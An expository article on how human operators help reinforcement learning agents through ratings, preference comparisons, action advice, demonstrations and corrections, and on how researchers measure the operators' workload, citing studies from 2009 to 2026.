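# Interfaces for human help to reinforcement learning agents, and how the workload on the human is measured

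## What a learning agent needs from people, and what helping costs them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the learning agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward rather than a programmed solution. The method has produced strong game players and dexterous robots, but it is often slow, and the agent has to make errors to learn from them. Engineers therefore often add a human operator, who rates the agent's behaviour, gives it advice, shows it what to do or corrects it. Training then also requires the operator's attention. These arrangements are studied in machine learning, which supplies the agents, and in human factors, a field that developed around aircraft cockpits and studies how much work a person at the controls can handle.

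### How an agent learns, and where it gets stuck

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a training system called HIL-SERL on several robot tasks. One task was to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. The state is what the agent can observe at a given moment, which here is camera images and the position of the arm. An action is a small movement of the gripper. The reward is 1 if a separately trained image classifier detects that the card is in the slot, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing this rule. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success or the end of the allotted time.

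The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a card inserted after 50 steps is worth 0.61, and one inserted after 100 steps is worth 0.37. Discounting therefore favors inserting the card quickly, even though the reward itself depends only on success.

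A new agent acts at random, and random movements almost never seat a memory card. Nearly every episode therefore returns zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing. In simulation, an agent can make up for this with a very large number of attempts. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a video-game agent that trained on 180 years of simulated play per day. A physical arm can't train this way because it has to practise in real time.

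Luo and colleagues measured how much human help matters on three of their tasks: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. Without human help, the agent failed every test trial on all three. With 200 recorded human demonstrations but no human intervention during training, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on the pan. The complete system reached 100% on all three after one to two hours of training. The value of a given kind of help therefore depends heavily on the task. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in simulated soccer in which just three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of agent learning.

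Safety is a separate reason to have a person supervise. An agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this in three Atari games by labelling certain outcomes catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Agents that trained without human supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Heavy penalties reduced the number but never brought the rate to zero. The paper attributes this in *Pong* to forgetting, because the agent had to repeat the mistake now and then to relearn that it was bad.

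A person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. The agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and in *Road Runner* the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The catastrophes were simple enough for a person to avert at the last moment without any skill at the game.

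### Five kinds of help

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person can do for an agent while it learns. Luo and colleagues relied on a fifth, correction.

- Evaluative feedback is a judgement, such as good or bad, on what the agent has just done.
- A preference comparison is a choice of the better of two samples of the agent's behaviour.
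- Action advice tells the agent which action to take in a given situation.
- In a demonstration, the operator performs the whole task and the agent learns from the record.
- In a correction, the operator takes over from a partly trained agent for a while, then hands control back.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Many robotics papers call a correction an intervention, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "correction" more broadly for any improved version of an imperfect attempt, whether the person pushes the robot into place or specifies a better action. Length is a fair way to tell a correction from a demonstration. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a demonstration often covers an entire episode and a correction only a few steps.

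### What workload is, and what it is not

One definition of workload, quoted in *The influence of physical and mental workload on the safe behavior*, is "the cost of accomplishing mission requirements for the human operator". *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for everything that affects a person's mind from outside, and "mental strain" for the immediate effect on that individual. Workload, as defined above, corresponds to strain. Two operators who supervise the same robot arm face the same stress, but the more experienced one may well be less tired afterward.

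This is why the difficulty of a task is a poor stand-in for workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, give the case of pupils who have the same lesson in a noisy classroom and in a quiet one. The learning task is identical, yet the pupils in the noisy room are likely to have the higher workload. (Longo and colleagues call the fixed property of the task its complexity, and keep "difficulty" for how hard a person finds it. Everyday speech runs the two together.)

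Performance can also be a misleading guide to workload. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators who notice a task getting harder put in more effort, so their results hold steady while the strain on them rises. A person may therefore be worn out even when the agent they are teaching learns well. Failing at a task also makes it feel more demanding, so an operator whose agent makes no progress may report a high workload partly for that reason.

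Workload also differs from usability, which is how well a system suits its users. Participants in *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of remote robot control, reported a low workload but gave the system a usability score below the average benchmark.

Two components of workload matter especially to someone helping a learning agent. Mental demand is how much thinking, deciding and watching a task requires, and temporal demand is how much time pressure its pace creates. Filling in a complicated tax return a month before the deadline has high mental demand and low temporal demand, while scanning groceries as a long queue waits has low mental demand and high temporal demand. Helping an agent can be like the tax return, as when an operator compares two long recordings of a robot at leisure, or like the scanning, as when an operator presses a good/bad key every few seconds while the robot moves.

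People seem to rate temporal demand by how rushed they felt, so a better interface can lower it even when the time limit stays the same. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compared direct remote control of a group of robots with an easier method that works through a helper robot. Average workload on a 21-point scale was 9.66 with the helper and 11.87 without it. The paper suggests that mental demand and effort account for most of the difference, and that temporal demand may have stayed much the same because both versions had the same time limit. In *Atlas* (2026), however, 14 participants used two interfaces for making sense of long records of an AI agent's work, and they reported lower temporal demand with one of them even though the time limits were equal.

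It is harder to say whether mental and temporal demand vary independently in practice. In a puzzle-solving experiment, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), temporal demand was the only workload rating that differed between the three conditions. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and no two conditions differed significantly, so this is weak evidence at best. All three studies used the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which respondents rate their workload on six scales.

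Researchers do not agree on what such ratings measure. Longo and colleagues reviewed 68 definitions of mental workload and found none that the whole field accepts. Babaei and colleagues sort the definitions by whether they base workload on the task's demands, the person's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these. They also quote an earlier review's statement that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is".

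Different definitions of workload can give different results for the same task. When a novice and an expert each correct the same robot arm, their workload is equal if the term means the demands of the task, but the novice's is probably higher if it means effort. Another well-known definition divides the time a task requires by the time available, so the comparison depends on how fast each person works. A paper that reports "reduced workload" could mean any of these. The operator's effort and strain are what matter for judging human help, because they determine whether a person can keep helping.

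### Three quantities that decide whether help is practical

Whether human help is practical depends on how much the agent gains, how many hours of human time the help takes, and how hard those hours are. Taylor and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing better learning, less advice from the teacher, and less cognitive load or stress on the teacher among the separate goals for teaching an agent. Giving less advice does not necessarily mean less work, since a person who gives one piece of advice an hour but has to watch the whole time to know when to give it saves very little effort.

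For one kind of arrangement, Saunders and colleagues wrote down the human time as a formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time, C, is the product of t, the seconds a person needs to judge one observation, ρ, the number of observations per catastrophe, and N, the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see before it can take over. In *Pong* the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would have a ρ of around 100,000, and the same training would take 110 days, because the person would spend about 22 hours judging observations for each catastrophe.

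Suppose the overseer of the *Pong* agent runs the game twice as fast, at 0.4 seconds per observation. The hours fall from 4.4 to 2.2, but the person has the same decisions to make and half as long for each, so temporal demand goes up. A hurried overseer may also make more mistakes, and the harm to the agent could easily outweigh the time saved. In *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues found labelling errors among their 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

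A virtual-reality experiment found a similar trade-off with real participants, in which prompting people produced more feedback but made it less useful for teaching a robot. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates next to a simulated robot and rate, with a thumbs up or thumbs down, whether it kept enough distance from others. Some participants opened the rating panel whenever they liked, while the system asked the rest for a rating after every third crate. Prompted participants gave more ratings (9.2 per person against 5.2), with no credible difference in reported workload or in the time each rating took. But the unprompted ratings were a far better reflection of how safe participants felt. The prompted ratings were 93% positive, perhaps because the question appeared just as the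 robot had completed a delivery.

Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting yields more data "without additional human effort". The workload scores support this, but if each rating took about as long in both groups, the prompted group spent roughly three quarters more time on rating in total. That difference would matter more over a working day than in a session of at most 15 minutes.

Published results often measure only part of the work of helping an agent. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) hands most corrections to automated controllers. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 84% to 90%. Lin and colleagues describe the lower percentage as a reduction in operator effort, but it counts only the steps a person controlled. A person could still take over as a safety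 override, and neither the success rate nor the step count measures how long someone had to watch or how tiring that was. Since the operator had to stay ready to take over, the job may have been easier than with HIL-SERL, or it may only have been more monotonous.

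## Choosing what kind of help the person gives

The five kinds of help require different abilities from the operator. Someone who can't steer a robot arm may still see at once which of two attempts went better. Even a operator who steers well may give poor ratings because the arm moves too fast to rate. The algorithms also use each kind of help differently, which affects how much human time a given improvement takes.

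### Evaluative feedback

The operator watches the agent and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The simplest way to use these ratings is to add them to the reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead used a method called TAMER, in which the agent ignores the task's own reward. The agent learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the operator would rate action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

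A TAMER agent treats each human rating as a direct label on recent behaviour, and doesn't add up future ratings as an ordinary agent adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive person already considers an action's long-term effects before rating it. The agent therefore learns by fitting a function to labelled examples, which is much easier than working out which of many earlier moves led to a reward.

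The difficulty is reaction time. One of the paper's tasks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person pressed a key, the car was already a few actions further on. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over several recent actions. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began t₁ seconds before the keypress and ended t₀ seconds before it receives this share of the credit:

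credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the person presses the key just as a 0.15-second step ends, the action in that step gets no credit, because hardly anyone reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to agents that learn from screen images. They replaced the simple model with a neural network, widened the range of delays to between 0.2 and 4 seconds, and trained the network to minimize a weighted squared error:

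loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here h is the operator's rating and w is the credit. When w is zero, the rating has no effect on the prediction for that action. People trained agents to play the Atari game *Bowling* with 15 minutes of ratings, and the agents often outscored their trainers. This result matters for choosing an operator because it shows that people can usefully rate play that is better than their own.

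Ratings require little skill but a lot of attention. A TAMER agent learns nothing from silence, since a silent operator may have stopped watching, so the operator has to keep pressing keys even when the agent is doing well. The benefit also comes early and then levels off. Nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when most automatic methods of the time had barely started to learn. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. After thousands of games, the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

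People's ratings are also inconsistent. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they didn't test this. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned about the same reward. Agents that learned from these ratings did only slightly worse than agents that learned from consistent simulated ratings, so some inconsistency is tolerable.

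### Preference comparisons

An operator who compares behaviors doesn't have to keep to a fixed scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or say that they couldn't compare the two. The system discarded the pairs that they couldn't compare.

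The algorithm uses the answers to fit a reward model, which predicts a reward for each moment of behaviour. Adding up the predictions over each clip gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of choice from 1952, converts these into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the person chose clip 2. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the predicted rewards. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

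In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of an agent's behavior. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Total human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Methods have improved since, but studies still collect hundreds of labels. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people supplied 500 comparisons for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks.

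Comparisons suit an operator with little time pressure, who can watch recordings, pause, and come back later. But some comparisons take much longer than five seconds, and the time per label doesn't show the total time unless the number of labels is also known. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people designing signals for a robot took 27 seconds on average for each query. With another interface, which let them search freely through possible behaviours, they spent only nine seconds on each one they tried. But they tried 73 on average, compared with 15 queries, so the free search took longer in total (654 seconds against 415).

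The choice of pairs also affects how hard it feels to compare them. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each compared six pairs of robot movements per task, with the pairs selected by three methods. On a seven-point scale of how easy it was to choose, CRED's method scored 6.0 and the other two scored 4.5 and 5.0. Even a slow choice can be informative, since hesitation suggests that the person values the two options about equally. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time a person takes to choose along with the choice itself, and this worked significantly better on collections of image preferences than using the choices alone.

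### From labels to hours

Multiplying the number of labels by the seconds per label gives too low an estimate of human time, because some of the labels will be wrong and the algorithm needs extra ones to make up for them. Suppose an operator picks the wrong clip at random with probability e. If a correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average answer is 1 − 2e, so the errors weaken the signal. The number of answers needed to detect a weak signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, which gives a rough rule:

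hours = N × s / [3600 × (1 − 2e)²]

N is the number of comparisons that would be enough if the operator made no errors, and s is the seconds per comparison. The rule is about right for close pairs, where answers vary anyway. It is too optimistic for obvious pairs, because one answer would be enough if it were sure to be error-free, but answers that may be wrong have to be checked against others.

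For example, a task that needs 1,000 error-free comparisons takes 1.1 hours at four seconds each. With a 10% error rate, the operator has to make about 1,560 comparisons, which takes 1.7 hours. If a deadline pushes the operator to three seconds per comparison and the error rate rises to 20%, the task needs about 2,780 comparisons and takes 2.3 hours, so the operator works under more time pressure and still finishes more than half an hour later.

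More labels cancel out only random errors. If an operator consistently misjudges some behaviour, the reward model learns the misjudgement. Some apparent errors, though, are real preferences. Five volunteers labelled clips for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), and most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons like one the paper illustrates. A movement can score highly and still look clumsy. If the labels are meant to capture what people want, the mistake in these comparisons is in the score.

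People can give more labels per hour if they compare whole groups of clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with ten people experienced in reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes training a simulated hopping robot by comparing pairs of clips, and another 21 minutes using an interface that showed groups of similar clips. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. By the rule above, that would be about twice as much useful information per minute.

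The true gain is probably smaller, because the several preferences generated by a single choice between two groups give the reward model overlapping information. Kompatscher and colleagues ran simulations with the same number of preferences for each method. Group comparisons did worse than pairs when an algorithm picked the groups, and slightly but not significantly better when the simulated person did. In the study with real people, the average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but ten participants were too few to establish a difference.

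Participants found pairs easier to use, and the person who trained the best agent described the group interface as "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues present the group interface as a way to reduce workload, which is accurate if workload means the number of decisions per label. An operator who has to work for hours might reasonably prefer pairs.

In a larger study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people judge text summaries and color-enhanced images through six interfaces. They also favor showing several items at once, and recommend having people rank the items with adjustable distances between them. It is doubtful how far this applies to a learning agent, because people would have to watch several videos of its behavior, whereas they can take in four images at a glance.

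### Action advice

In the simplest version of action advice, the agent takes the action that the operator names and learns from the result. The agent can learn more per keypress from advice than from a rating. Naming one of n possible actions conveys log₂(n) bits of information, or three bits if there are eight actions, whereas a rating of good or bad conveys only one. But the operator has to know the right action before the agent moves.

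*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) found that people were much better at giving advice than ratings, at least in Mountain Car. The study recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten rated the agent's last action by agreeing or disagreeing with it, which added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten advised the agent to go left or right next. All the students first heard an explanation of the best strategy. They then had half a second per step to press a key, and each trained a single agent until they thought it had learned the task or they no longer wanted to continue.

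The advisers were about twice as accurate as the raters, meaning that a larger share of their input matched the best action. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). The advisers also gave input on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). Bignold and colleagues conclude that people are willing to give advice for longer, but they base this on the number of steps, not on minutes. The two groups were about equally content with how much time they had spent.

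The advisers responded almost twice as often, as a share of the steps on which they could have responded (p = 0.11). Most researchers would not call that difference significant, but Bignold and colleagues do because they set their threshold at 0.1146. That is exactly the p-value of another of their results, participants' ratings of how well the agent followed their input. The accuracy result is solid, but the findings on engagement are tentative.

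Bignold and colleagues suspect that the raters were inaccurate because they pressed the key too late. In Mountain Car the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is still good advice a step later. A late "disagree" is applied to a different action, which may well have been a good one. TAMER's credit formula handles this delay in Mountain Car, but the agents in the experiment applied each rating to the latest action, so the experiment compared advice with a weak version of evaluative feedback. The students had also just learned a simple rule for the right action, and advice would presumably lose much of its advantage in a task where the operator has no such rule.

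The raters also gave mostly positive ratings (66% on average), and one person gave only positive ones. An agent that receives mostly praise learns little about which actions to drop.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration leaves a record of each state and the action that the operator took in it. The agent could simply copy this record, but then it would have little chance of becoming better than the operator. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) combines copying with reinforcement learning. The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An extra loss makes sure that the demonstrated action, a_E, scores higher than the others:

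J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The margin l(a_E, a) is zero for the demonstrated action and positive for every other action. If the margin is 0.8, the demonstrated action has a value of 2.0, and the best alternative has a value of 1.5, then the alternative plus the margin is 2.3 and the loss is 0.3. Training pushes the two values apart until the alternative is at least 0.8 lower. Without this loss, an action that nobody demonstrated could keep a high value by accident, because the record contains no evidence against it.

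The margin loss applies only to the operator's actions, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains. The agent also learns from its own experience in the usual way. Later work applied the method to teams of agents, including the five drones in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

A good demonstration can take minutes to record. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) had 54 people use smartphones to control real robot arms over the internet. The tasks were finding objects in a cluttered bin, stacking cups and bowls, and flattening laundry. In one week the participants recorded 2,144 demonstrations averaging 186 seconds each, for a total of 111 hours. Mandlekar and colleagues estimate that demonstrations in an earlier collection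 of simpler tasks, such as picking and pouring, lasted about six seconds.

In the two tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues analysed, completion times fell steadily with experience as people learned to turn the phone more skilfully without moving it any faster. A beginner's first few demonstrations are therefore likely to take the longest and be the least worth copying.

A person can't always demonstrate a task. Knox and Stone give the examples of a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly, and robots with more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle. They add that advice is also difficult when a person can see that an agent did badly but doesn't know why. In all of these cases, the person can still give ratings or comparisons.

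### Corrections

The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a shift in robotics from complete demonstrations to corrections, which focus the operator's effort on the states where the agent tends to fail. It cites one system that generates many artificial corrections from a few human ones, and another that lets the operator nudge the robot without interrupting it.

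The usual algorithm pools corrections with the agent's own experience. Each step leaves a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, whoever was in control. All the records go into a store called a replay buffer, and the algorithm repeatedly draws samples from it. In the simplest version, each sample moves the estimate Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available there. Nothing in this expression depends on who chose the action. If an operator takes over beside the slot on the motherboard and seats the memory card 20 steps later, repeated updates raise the value of the state at the takeover to about 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The agent then has a reason to go back to that state, and it can go on to find a quicker way to finish than the operator's. HIL-SERL pools corrections in this way.

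*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies a weakness in pooling. An episode that succeeds after a correction contains both the agent's mistake and the operator's correction, and an algorithm that treats all the steps alike can give the mistake some of the credit for the success. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the algorithm also uses the timing of each takeover to adjust the reward. This makes sense because operators rarely take over when things are going well.

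The operator's actions may also be poor. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that corrections need not be optimal, and *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections to humanoid robots will vary in quality because the robots are hard to control. *ROVE* also cites earlier work in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot hand jump abruptly. Taking over is harder than demonstrating the task from a tidy starting position, even if it takes far less time, because the operator has to understand an unfamiliar and possibly worsening situation within seconds and then get the robot out of it.

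Automated controllers can take over part of this work, as in UniIntervene++. Its predecessor, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reduced human interventions by 57% compared with existing methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

### How the kinds of help compare

Researchers can compare kinds of help fairly by training the same agents with each of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a common mathematical basis for this. It assumes that the probability of a person's response grows exponentially with the reward of the behaviour it represents, and that a parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. A correction can then be treated as a comparison in which the person prefers the improved attempt to the original, so the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons also applies to corrections.

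*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used the same idea to train agents in ten simulated environments on six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Judgements about whole clusters of similar situations generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. A program generated all the feedback, with 10,000 examples of each type, and a demonstration is no harder for a program to produce than a rating. The experiment therefore can't show which type of help makes the best use of a person's time.

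Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), studied the human side. They recruited 144 people online. Half of them worked with a simulated spacecraft landing between two flags, and the other half with image captions. Everyone tried four ways of teaching, with five questions for each. In the landing task these were

- flying the lander with the keyboard, which is a demonstration,
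- giving a video of a landing a thumbs up or thumbs down,
- choosing the better of two videos, and
- marking the best part of a video with a slider.

(The paper calls the slider task "evaluating", and it is not what evaluative feedback means here. The thumbs up or down is closer to that.)

Marking the best part was the clear loser. In both halves of the study, participants rated it as the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and it took them the longest. Among the other three, landing participants found choosing between two videos more demanding than giving a thumbs up or down, and slower than either rating or flying. They were also less confident in their choices. This is some evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are easier for people than ratings. (The paper's test statistic for mental effort, 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, is impossible alongside its p-value,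 and is probably a p-value printed in the wrong place. The comparisons between pairs of methods look unaffected.)

Koppol and colleagues expected flying the lander to do worse than it did, because a person could produce so many different flights. It was the landing group's favorite, followed by choosing between videos. The caption group liked thumbs up or down best, and typing a caption came third. People may like to demonstrate when the task is a game and dislike it when the task is typing.

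Participants also pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, a secondary task in which slower reactions should indicate a higher workload. Reaction times didn't match the workload ratings. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking the best part of the image, which they had rated the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people had more opportunities to respond to the circle because marking took so long. In the landing task, people didn't rate flying as significantly more demanding than giving a thumbs up or down, but they reacted more slowly while flying, perhaps because it keeps the hands and eyes busy.

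The study measured only the burden of teaching, not its benefit, because no agent learned from the answers. It also left out action advice and corrections. Still, it helps explain why ratings did so badly in Mountain Car. Koppol's participants found it easy to rate a landing after watching all of it, whereas Bignold's had half a second to rate a single action. The pace of the task seems to have mattered more than the kind of help.

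Pace also limits how much damage human help can prevent. An operator rates or compares behaviour only after it has happened, so these kinds of help suit simulations and other settings where the agent can fail safely. Advice and corrections can stop a mistake, but only if the operator is watching and has time to react. A demonstration gives the agent a competent starting point but doesn't protect it later, when it begins to try its own actions. The table lists the conditions that favour each kind of help.

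| Kind of help | Operator's skill | Pace of the task | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The operator can tell good from bad, even without being able to do the task | Slow enough to rate single actions, or the algorithm allows for reaction time | Low, because ratings come after the action |
| Preference comparison | The operator can tell better from worse but can't keep to a fixed scale | Any pace, because the operator watches recordings | Low, or the agent practises in simulation |
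| Action advice | The operator knows the right action, ideally from a simple rule | The right action stays the same for several steps | Moderate to high, if the advice arrives in time |
| Demonstration | The operator can do the whole task with the available controls and has practised | The operator can keep up at the controls | High at the start of training, when random actions would do damage |
| Correction | The operator can judge a bad situation quickly and recover from it | Slow enough to take over before harm is done | High, provided someone is watching |

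## Designing what the person sees and controls

The kind of help determines what the operator has to tell the agent, but how hard that is also depends on the interface. An operator who can see a robot arm drifting off course and has a good controller can correct it in seconds. With a poor camera view and an awkward joystick, the same correction may come too late to help.

### What to show of the agent's state

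A working agent produces more information than anyone can follow, so the designer has to decide what to show on the screen and how to arrange it. Arrangement alone can make a large difference. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for software agents that run on language models and leave long records of their reasoning and actions. The interface shows each record at four levels of detail, from a timeline of how long each activity took to a technical log. Eight people answered questions about one record in AgentGUI and another in a standard dashboard with the same kinds of information. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023), got 93% right instead of 80%, and reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration.

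These participants were looking up information, with hints about where to look. An operator deciding whether to step in doesn't know in advance which question to ask, and Zhao and colleagues leave live steering to future work. A layout is probably poor if operators spend more time searching than helping, or if their help comes too late to suit the situation.

With recorded behaviour, the screen can also show what the operator hasn't judged yet. The group interface that Kompatscher and colleagues tested has two linked views. One shows samples of the agent's behaviour in a branching circular chart, and the other plays the two groups of videos that the operator is comparing. An interface that shows only a stream of pairs doesn't give the operator this overview.

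When the operator watches live, the harder problem is noticing a change at all. A designer can highlight important changes, but if everything important lights up, the highlights compete with one another and people learn to ignore them. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, try to solve this by making the interface itself a learning agent. Their example is a screen on which one person watches four delivery drones. Each drone has eight icons, for things like battery level, wind speed and whether the rotors work. At every step the system chooses which of the 32 icons to highlight, and it receives this reward:

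reward = −Σ w × |actual value − value the operator believes| − H × (number of highlights)

The weight w reflects how much an icon matters. It is 100 for the rotors and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. H is the penalty for a highlight and is set at 500. If a rotor fails, its value drops from 1 to 0, and each step in which the operator hasn't noticed adds a penalty of 100. Highlighting the icon for one step therefore reduces the total penalty only if it prevents more than five such steps.

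The system can't observe what an operator believes, so it uses a simulated operator instead. A model of human gaze predicts which icon the person will look at next, and the simulated operator then knows that icon's value. All the results come from simulated users, and they are examples, not measurements. In one, a drone ran into dangerous wind just as its rotor recovered. The system highlighted only the rotor, and removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at both icons. A fixed rule might have kept both lit for five seconds. In other cases the system failed to highlight something critical. Klößner and colleagues explain that it learns not to highlight an icon if H is too high or if the gaze model predicts that the person won't look. The simulation also doesn't allow for people looking at an icon without taking it in.

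Operators miss events when the interface highlights too few of them. If it highlights too many, operators respond to the highlights later and later, including the ones that matter.

### What to show of its confidence and progress

The screen should presumably show where the agent is uncertain. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) gives the example of a robot that is still uncertain about merging. A teacher who knows this can demonstrate merging several times and skip what the robot can already do, so the robot should need fewer demonstrations in total.

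An experiment with the game Tetris gave a less encouraging result. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, recruited 70 people online to train TAMER agents, which learn only from a person's good and bad ratings. They dropped 19 who never started or who trained several agents by mistake. The other 51 could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days. All of them had the same learning algorithm and the same keys, but they saw different things above the game:

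- 16 people saw nothing extra.
- 16 people saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.
- 19 people saw a similar bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

The uncertainty score measured how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given a rating:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar rated boards. If these are 10, 20 and 40, the score is 17.5. Once the trainer rates the current board, that board becomes its own nearest match, the distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the score falls to 6. It falls by the same amount whether the rating is good or bad, right or wrong.

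| | No chart | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | baseline | 220% more | 128% more |
| Ratings given | baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

People who saw either chart gave more ratings, and the increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.034 for performance and 0.016 for uncertainty). Those who saw the uncertainty chart gave by far the most ratings but ended up with the worst agents. Li and colleagues explain this with a saying about organizations, "you get what you measure". People who saw the agent's score tried to raise it, and people who saw the agent's uncertainty tried to shrink the bar, which any keypress would do.

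The explanation is plausible, but the difference it explains may not be real. Neither chart significantly changed the agents' final performance compared with no chart (p = 0.27 and 0.24). These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.5 for both. Li and colleagues point out that the uncertainty group stayed below the others throughout training and the performance group stayed above them. But each checkpoint measured the same agents, so a group that happened to include a few excellent trainers would stay ahead throughout.

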